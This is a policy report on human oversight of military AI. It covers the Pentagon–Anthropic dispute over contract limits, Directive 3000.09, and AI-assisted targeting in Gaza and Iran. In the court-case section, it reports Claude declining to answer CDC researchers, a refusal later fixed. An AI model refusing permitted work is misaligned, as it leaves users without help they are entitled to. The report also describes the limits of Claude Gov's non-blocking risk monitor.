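# Binding human oversight and targeting audits for military AI from every vendor: proposals and precedents

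## Human oversight, targeting and the rules in force

Human oversight of military AI is people's power to understand, approve, supervise or stop a computer system's part in the use of force. In the United States, that power rests mostly on policy that the Defense Department writes for itself (the Trump administration has renamed it the Department of War, but this report uses the older name). Some members of Congress and advocacy groups want a law to guarantee that power instead. Such a law could hold the military to the same rules whichever vendor it buys from. A vendor is any company that supplies a military with an AI model or a system built on one. A companion proposal is the targeting audit, in which someone outside the unit that carried out a strike uses records made at the time to check whether the decision to strike followed the rules.

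The question became pressing in 2026, when US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model during the war with Iran, inside Palantir's AI-assisted targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. This account comes from press reports summarized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act.

### One strike, from first image to damage assessment

In an invented case, a surveillance drone films a fenced yard on the edge of a port town at 06:10. A detection model labels one vehicle in the yard a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.91. Other software compares the yard with older satellite pictures, radio intercepts and a map, then drafts a file with the coordinates, the site's apparent function and the buildings nearby. Military staffs call this work target development, and an analyst is supposed to test the file before it goes further. A ranking tool puts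 the launcher fourth among the day's sixty candidates. A tool for choosing weapons, a task known as "weaponeering", proposes a 500-pound bomb and predicts damage as far as the bakery across the road.

At 09:40 a commander, with a lawyer beside her, reads a one-page summary and approves the strike. An aircraft drops the bomb, which steers itself to the coordinates. At 11:00 the drone films the yard again. Another model compares the pictures and proposes the word "destroyed", which an analyst accepts or rejects.

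US joint doctrine arranges the same work as a cycle of six phases: setting the commander's objectives, developing and ranking targets, analyzing the available weapons, deciding and assigning forces, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Staffs go through the cycle over days for planned targets and may compress it into minutes for a target that appears suddenly. The middle phases involve a lot of paperwork. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Joint Chiefs manual on target development, which warns in bold type that careless target development could have harmful strategic consequences for the United States and its allies. Mistakes in earlier phases carry through to later ones. If planners use a five-year-old map and the yard they target now belongs to a bus company, the bomb will hit buses even if every later step is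 done correctly.

All the software the commander relied on was decision support, because it found, ranked or recommended, and a person decided whether to strike. If she instead sends a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, to search a ten-kilometre square and hit any rocket launcher it finds, no person has picked the particular launcher it hits. The munition is an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are decades old. Americans for Responsible Innovation list the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system, the Patriot air-defence missile and Harpy-class loitering munitions, all of which can engage under set conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. The older ones run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace their behaviour afterwards, but nobody can fully specify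 in advance what a trained model will do outside the conditions of its training.

The human's role also varies. A person "in the loop" must approve each strike, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can stop a strike, which goes ahead if they do nothing. Suppose one operator supervises twelve munitions and receives an alert identifying each one's target eight seconds before impact. She has the formal power to stop them, but very little chance to use it if two alerts coincide. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this kind of supervision turns into rubber-stamping under combat conditions. But an officer who clicks "approve" after a few seconds with a machine-written summary may exercise less judgment than a supervisor with ten quiet minutes.

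### The law of war and legal reviews of weapons

The commander at 09:40 has the same legal duties whatever software she uses. Under the duty of distinction, she must direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Under proportionality, she must not attack if she expects harm to civilians that would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage. Under precaution, she and her planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong. States wrote these duties into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of the three duties as customary law.

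Software can estimate how many people will be in the bakery at a given hour, but it can't settle whether that number is "excessive", because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against rocket launchers. Lawyers also judge the commander by the information reasonably available to her at the time, so the outcome alone proves neither that she broke the law nor that anyone took care. An auditor therefore needs to know what was on the screen at 09:40, because the crater and the casualty count aren't enough to decide the legal question.

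A separate legal review takes place much earlier, before a military acquires a new weapon. The military's lawyers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target at all. Article 36 of the same protocol requires member states to conduct this review, and the Defense Department conducts one under its own directives. The review covers the weapon's intended use and does not determine whether a particular strike was lawful. It also depends on someone classifying the system as a weapon.

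The department has been trying to make these reviews faster. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted legal reviews finished within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, would be exempt from extensive review. The ten-day figure comes from the September text, and Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the guidance, as Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Ten days may well be enough to review a jammer or a net-gun, but it looks short for a model whose behaviour depends on its training data. In a CNN report published by KTVZ, a former Special Operations Command legal adviser expected a growing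 need for lawyers at every stage from purchase to firing.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. (A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.) The central sentence of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires developers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum level. Britain's armed forces use a similarly open-ended phrase, "appropriate human oversight", as The Cove, the Australian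 Army's professional journal, notes in a comparison of allied standards.

Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In 2026 a department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, a phrase that appeared nowhere in department policy. The 2023 policy section does not require one either. An operator who launches a munition into a ten-kilometre square may satisfy the directive if senior officials think her judgment at launch was appropriate.

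Developers must also verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its operators intended; if it can't, it must break off or ask for further input. Controls must show operators the system's status and give them clear steps for switching functions on and off. The department also wants technology and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This is the closest the directive comes to an audit, and the relevant personnel are the department's own.

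New autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official, and all three must approve again. A modified weapon goes back through both stages if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule is sensible for software that changes often, but someone inside the department has to judge whether a change is large enough to require new approval.

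Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select only materiel (equipment, not people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

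Department guidance must require officials to document why a weapon fits one of these exempt groups. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", a provision Breaking Defense (2023) noted in both the old and the new version.

Outsiders cannot tell how often the department has used this review process. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, which the outlet took to mean that either no project had met the criteria or every project that did had received a waiver. When civil-society groups asked a department official in January 2023 whether any system had gone through the review, the official would not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the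 department gave the same answer that September, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department had still disclosed little. CSIS called the process incredibly rigorous, and it is demanding on paper, but outsiders cannot check whether it has ever stopped a bad weapon or been applied to one.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, or systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion covers nearly all the software in the hypothetical strike, because the detection model, the ranking tool and the weapon-choice tool are not weapons. The bomb needs no senior review either, because it counts as operator-directed once the commander has approved the target. An AI-assisted strike can therefore comply with the American rules on autonomy without any senior review,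 even if software found the target, ranked it and chose the bomb.

The directive's definition of failure has the same limit. In the 2012 edition, as quoted by FAS, an "unintended engagement" meant force that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". This describes a machine that departs from its operators' wishes, so on a plain reading it excludes the strike on the bus company's yard, which everyone in the chain intended to hit.

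Members of the House Armed Services Committee want to close part of the gap with a 2027 defence bill that would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that recommends targets, weapons or plans. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the targeting software should itself be treated as a weapon system. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

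The department's purchasing rules do not fill this gap well either. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traced a hypothetical AI programme through the department's procedure for buying software. It found that controls for human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents rather than included in the steps that programme offices must follow, which left those offices to interpret the controls themselves.

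### Rules under revision in 2026

Congress never voted on Directive 3000.09. The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the 2023 text, and the department can replace it in the same way. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue it and requires a review of the directive every year after that. The order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and that people can monitor and correct. It keeps commanders accountable for lawful use and also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

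Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger US troops and allies. He asked how the department would offset the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Senator Mark Kelly had put a provision into the Senate's defence bill that would write the 2023 policy into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The 90-day period ended on 3 September. As of early December, no revision of the January 2023 directive is publicly known.

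The doctrine for choosing targets has already changed. In April 2026 the department approved a new edition of its joint targeting publication without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters who had seen it described it in June, in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new edition predicts a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which in the invented strike would mean that a person supervises the strike instead of approving it. It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

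The passage, from a chapter on the future of targeting, is not an order to remove people from targeting. Elsewhere, the publication warns against over-reliance on AI output and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. Asked about the story, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Still, doctrine shapes what staffs train for, and changes to joint doctrine reach the services' manuals. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists a new edition of the service's targeting manual that includes updates from the joint one. The joint publication is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018.

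### Binding rules and the parts of an audit regime

For the purposes of these proposals, a rule on military AI is *binding* if it is a law that the regulated body cannot waive alone. Directive 3000.09 is not binding, because the Department of Defense can both waive and rewrite it. Presidential memoranda are not binding either. Trump's order of June 2026 rescinded an earlier national security memorandum in a single sentence, and under the order's closing provisions nobody can enforce it in court. A statute can also fail to be binding if Congress lets the Secretary of Defense suspend it alone.

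A plain memo is weaker still, as the department's treatment of one suggests. In 2021 it circulated six tenets for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects and published the answers in October 2026. Officials on four of the ten projects told the GAO that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Only three of the ten authorised posts in the office that teaches the tenets were filled. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. Ten projects is a small sample and some were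 at an early stage, so the figures are weak evidence about the other 290 or so.

European law does not supply the missing statute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds companies and public bodies across the Union, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. A vendor that sells one image-recognition system to hospitals and another only to an army has duties under the Act only for the hospital system.

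Binding law still needs a way to check whether people obey it. An audit regime has four parts: a duty, a record, an independent checker and a sanction. In the port town, the duty might be to confirm the yard's use from a source less than 30 days old. The record would hold the model's version, its score, the age of the map and what the commander saw before she approved. The checker would be someone whose career does not depend on her or her superiors. If the record showed that the map was five years old, a sanction would have to follow, such as discipline, suspension of the tool or a loss of funds.

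Measured this way, Directive 3000.09 is strongest on duties, mainly those for design and testing. Its records concern weapons programmes (why a weapon is exempt, how it performed in tests, what data to collect after fielding), and none is a log of individual strikes. The under secretaries, test officials and lawyers who check compliance all answer to the Secretary of Defense. The directive names no penalty for fielding a weapon without the required approvals.

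## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits

With no statute in place, some of the firmest written limits on American military AI came from a company's terms of use. Anthropic barred the Defense Department from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department told Anthropic to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the department excluded Claude from its supply chain. Two courts have ruled in opposite ways on the exclusion, and neither ruling settles what the military may do with AI.

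### From contract to ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since November 2024, at first through a partnership with Palantir, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. In July 2025 the Defense Department's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that summer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, and the two sides mostly do not dispute the facts in it.

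Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up all but two of the restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every department contract for AI services, ordering in a memo that they include "any lawful use" language.

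Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's research chief, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft clauses for three months. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

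Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Congress had created the designation to keep sabotaged or infiltrated technology out of sensitive systems, and CGTN (2026) reported that no US company had publicly received it before. The talks continued, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

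### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers "any person" who might manipulate a product in ways that disrupt its function.

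The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case under section 3252 and suspended the government's measures in March. In its final ruling on 27 August, the court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had not shown that the company met the statute's definition of a risk. By then the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude inside military systems. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. But the judge also wrote that the department was free to choose any AI vendor.

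In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that heard the FASCSA case, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases in wartime. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how the model functions. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that whether the statute applies depends on what the company does.

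The evidence behind the fear of a refusal looks thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists as evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The California ruling describes what seem to be the same episodes more mildly. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The objection to an operation was a comment by an unnamed executive to another software vendor, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and deferred to him on national security. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she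 read FASCSA, like the other statute, as requiring malicious intent.

For now, the California injunction blocks the broader measures, but the FASCSA order lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary over Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive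 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. No decision on the request is publicly known as of early December.

### What other vendors accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. In a statement at the end of February, it said that its models would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance, limits that resemble Anthropic's. The contract language it released is less restrictive. It allows all lawful purposes and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

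Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, the clause seems to add little to what the department already requires of itself. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety software running. Amodei called this software "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff at a company meeting in March that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes the remark from a partial transcript reviewed by CNBC.

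The best evidence in the court record about Google and xAI comes from the Pentagon. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. His January memo requires the "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts. Both suggest that Google and xAI accepted the clause or would have to, but neither shows the wording of the companies' contracts. The full agreements of all three vendors remain undisclosed, so outsiders can't compare the exceptions or determine what each company can see of how its model is used and what it could do about a breach.

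### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws, and the president commands the armed forces within them, but nobody voted for Amodei. In a statement quoted by CGTN, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". A company that makes artillery shells doesn't choose where the army fires them. If AI companies could make such choices, one vendor might forbid strikes near religious sites while another forbade helping a particular ally, and planners would have to check each mission against each vendor's restrictions.

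Timing is a further worry. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A base commander with attack drones four minutes away can't wait for the company to answer the phone. Anthropic presumably meant the exception as a concession, but the department took it as a claim to approve operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, makes the broader argument that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but the military can't depend on a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

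The weakest part of this argument is the word "lawful". No statute governs human control of autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" of them comes close to meaning any use that complies with the general law of war and the department's own policies.

Anthropic made a different argument for each of its two limits. On weapons, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake would do. A developer has some standing to say this, since it has trained and tested the model and knows many of the ways it fails. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law is out of date. Agencies can lawfully hold many scattered pieces of information about a person, and lawmakers wrote the rules before software could combine them for millions of people at once. An agency could therefore act legally at every step and still produce a result that Congress never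 considered.

Amodei conceded much of the Pentagon's main point. His February statement said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. So the company was claiming a right to decline certain work, which is narrower than a veto over operations. Its evidence on reliability is harder to assess. The California ruling reports what Anthropic believed from its training and testing, but gives no figures for how often Claude picks a wrong target or under what conditions. The reliability objection would also no longer apply if a later model were good enough. The argument about surveillance law would still apply however much the model improved, and might become stronger.

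A third position, that Congress should set one rule for every vendor, draws on both sides' arguments. If elected officials ought to decide, a statute debated by 535 of them has more democratic authority than a secretary's memo, and if the law is out of date, legislators can update it. A rule addressed to the department as the user would cover Claude, its competitors and any model the department builds itself. Vendors that want safeguards would also no longer risk losing contracts to competitors that don't ask for them.

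Congress might do the job badly. It moves slowly, and it could copy "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, which would make a vague standard permanent. It could also permit the uses that Anthropic refused. A president might object that Congress was interfering with command in war. That objection has some force against a law that directs a particular strike, but less against general standards, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces.

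The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves room for such a law. The majority compared the danger of restricted models failing in the middle of an operation with the danger of unrestricted ones inventing targets, according to РБК-Україна's *Anthropic потрапить до чорного списку Пентагону*, a Ukrainian report drawing on Ars Technica. It left the president and the defence secretary to balance the two. But the judges were interpreting a purchasing statute, and Congress can pass another statute that balances these dangers differently.

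### How little one vendor's limits bind

Anthropic's limits would not have affected the port-town strike, because all the software used there was decision support and a commander approved the attack. The limits also allowed Claude's reported role in the Iran war, as long as people approved the strikes.

Even within their scope, the limits lasted only as long as the department wanted to keep using Anthropic's products. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave components 180 days to remove them. Replacing a model that staff have built into their work takes time and money, so a vendor has some bargaining power at first. But once a competitor accepts "all lawful uses", analysts can put the same questions to that company's model without the two limits. The court victory in California doesn't change this, since the injunction never required the department to buy Claude.

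A vendor also can't enforce limits on work it can't see. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and the company cannot read the department's prompts. Claude Gov, the version built for national-security users, scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block any use. As an audit regime, the arrangement had a duty in the contract and the beginnings of a record in the scores, but no outside party to check compliance. Anthropic's only practical sanction was to withdraw over a breach, which it would probably never learn about.

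Secrecy weakens the limits further. The public knows in some detail what Anthropic permitted because the company sued and the court described the terms. If the two sides had signed the draft that Michael thought was close to agreement, legislators and reporters might never have learned what limits it set. The two sides could also have changed the terms at the next renewal without anyone outside noticing.

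Training Claude itself to refuse certain uses might avoid these problems, because the refusals would work even on a network that Anthropic can't see. But the department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, so they can catch much of this training before the model is in use. The D.C. Circuit has also now accepted such training as grounds for exclusion. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. A vendor that trains effective limits into its model may therefore give the department a legal reason to exclude it.

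### Refusal as a way to force a debate

A defender of Anthropic could accept all this and still say that the refusal worked, because it made the question public. There is good evidence for that. The lawsuits put Hegseth's ultimatum, the competing arguments and the limits of vendor monitoring on the record. Groups as different as retired military officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit. Former CIA director Leon Panetta joined them in October, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Congress also took up bills on human control in the months that followed.

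It is less clear how much of this the refusal caused. The war with Iran began at about the same time, and a US strike hit a girls' school on the war's first day, so legislators had other reasons to ask about targeting. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* says the dispute drew attention to the risks of autonomous weapons, but that states and civil society had already debated them for more than a decade. It also says the new attention largely missed civilian protection. The judges who heard the dispute had to rule on free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of "manipulate", but did not have to decide how much supervision a weapon needs.

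The effect may also be hard to repeat. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the September decision could apply to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. A smaller company with the same objections now has a strong reason to sign the contract, or to decline it without saying why.

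## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran, and how well people check machines

Claude was reportedly used in the Iran war to help staff find and rank targets for people to approve. When software has that role, the main safeguard is the person who checks its output. Much of the public evidence on how such checks work in wartime comes from Gaza and Iran, and most of the detail comes from anonymous sources.

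### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* says the system marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. In the first weeks of the war it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes. According to the version ProgressiveHub republished, the article draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had personally worked with AI-generated targets. The magazine shared their accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation.

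The most quoted claim is about how long staff spent on each target. One source said, in a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the marked person was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had picked that person. The same source, identified only as B., also told +972 that a human had to verify the target "for just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams. An opinion column on the investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives Lavender's reported error rate as 10 percent.

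If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all of them in about 206 hours. But what the officer checks matters more than how long it takes. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman using her brother's phone, but not a male nurse with the same name as a fighter. An officer could do this check carefully every time and still approve nearly all of the machine's mistakes.

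The Israeli military accepts that its intelligence officers use AI, but says that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, which it says comply with the law of war. Little of this contradicts the six officers, who also said that a person authorized each bombing. The two sides disagree about what that person did before approving it, and no public record resolves the disagreement.

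Human decisions also explain part of what the officers and others described. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites a Washington Post investigation that found Israel used AI to generate new targets after it had exhausted a list built up over years. Around the same time, the military reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept per targeted Hamas operative from one to 15. Commanders chose that number, so it would have been the same even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate.

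### What officials have confirmed about Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which covers the Middle East, said in a video message in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* treats this as the first official confirmation and quotes his promise that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper did not name any products in those remarks or explain how much work a final decision involves.

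Other officials have named the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a Maven user can manage targets, choose an aircraft or other asset, order the strike and watch its effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven had combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that officials later said staffs had used Maven to help plan and coordinate 13,000 airstrikes over 38 days.

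Stanley made the most specific claim in a sworn declaration to a federal court in Mississippi in June. He said "frontier workflows" in Maven had enabled US forces to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" (quoted in Gungor (2026), *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war*). He credited Grok Gov, a government version of the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, with greatly increasing efficiency.

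Stanley's statement carries more weight than a press leak because he made it under oath, but he was testifying in a lawsuit about gas turbines, not targeting. The civil-rights group NAACP had sued xAI over the turbines, which power one of its data centres. Stanley was arguing that the military needed the data centre kept running, so he had a reason to make Grok sound important. He identified none of the 2,000 targets, as Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used* points out, and the published passages don't show whether Grok found targets, ranked them, matched them to weapons or summarized documents.

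### What the press reported about Claude

The evidence on Claude's role comes from journalists. The Washington Post reported on 4 March that Centcom had used Claude through Maven, and others have repeated the claim with varying confidence. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states as fact that Claude helped "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the campaign's first 24 hours. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, qualifies its account of Claude's role with "according to reporting".

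Accounts of the 1,000 figure also differ in wording. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Post as saying that AI helped the military "strike" 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Generating 1,000 targets in a day requires very fast analysis, but striking that many may not, because the list could have been finished earlier.

Claude and Grok may both have been in use, since Maven can use more than one model. But Kane and Chaudhry also write that until 1 May the department had cleared only one frontier AI vendor for its most highly classified networks. It is therefore unclear where Grok was running during a 38-day air war that began in February, though it may have been on a less classified network. Outsiders cannot tell which model, if any, handled a particular target.

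### How much time the pace left for review

The last column of the table shows roughly how many small review teams, based on the reported figures, would have to work without a break to give each target 20 minutes of attention just before the strike. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and real reviews vary widely.

| Reported pace | Basis | One target every | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Press reports | 86 seconds | 14 |
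| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Stanley's sworn statement | 173 seconds | 7 |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | Officials, via Breaking Defense | 253 seconds | 5 |

The 86 seconds doesn't prove that nobody could have reviewed the targets properly, though people often cite it as proof. Keeping fourteen teams working at a time takes 28 teams on 12-hour shifts, and a headquarters that runs a war in the Middle East can find 28 teams. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven, the programme behind the software, for a pace of 5,000 targets in a day. That is one every 17 seconds, less than the 20 seconds reported from Gaza, and would take about 70 teams at a time.

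A bigger problem with the calculation is that it measures how fast the bombs fell, not how long people spent reviewing each target. The United States had watched Iran's bases for years. An analyst might have studied a radar site for a month in 2024 and a lawyer might have cleared it in 2025, even if the missile arrived 86 seconds after the previous one. If staff spread their final reviews of the first 1,000 targets over the five days before the war, three teams splitting the work could have spent 20 minutes on each target.

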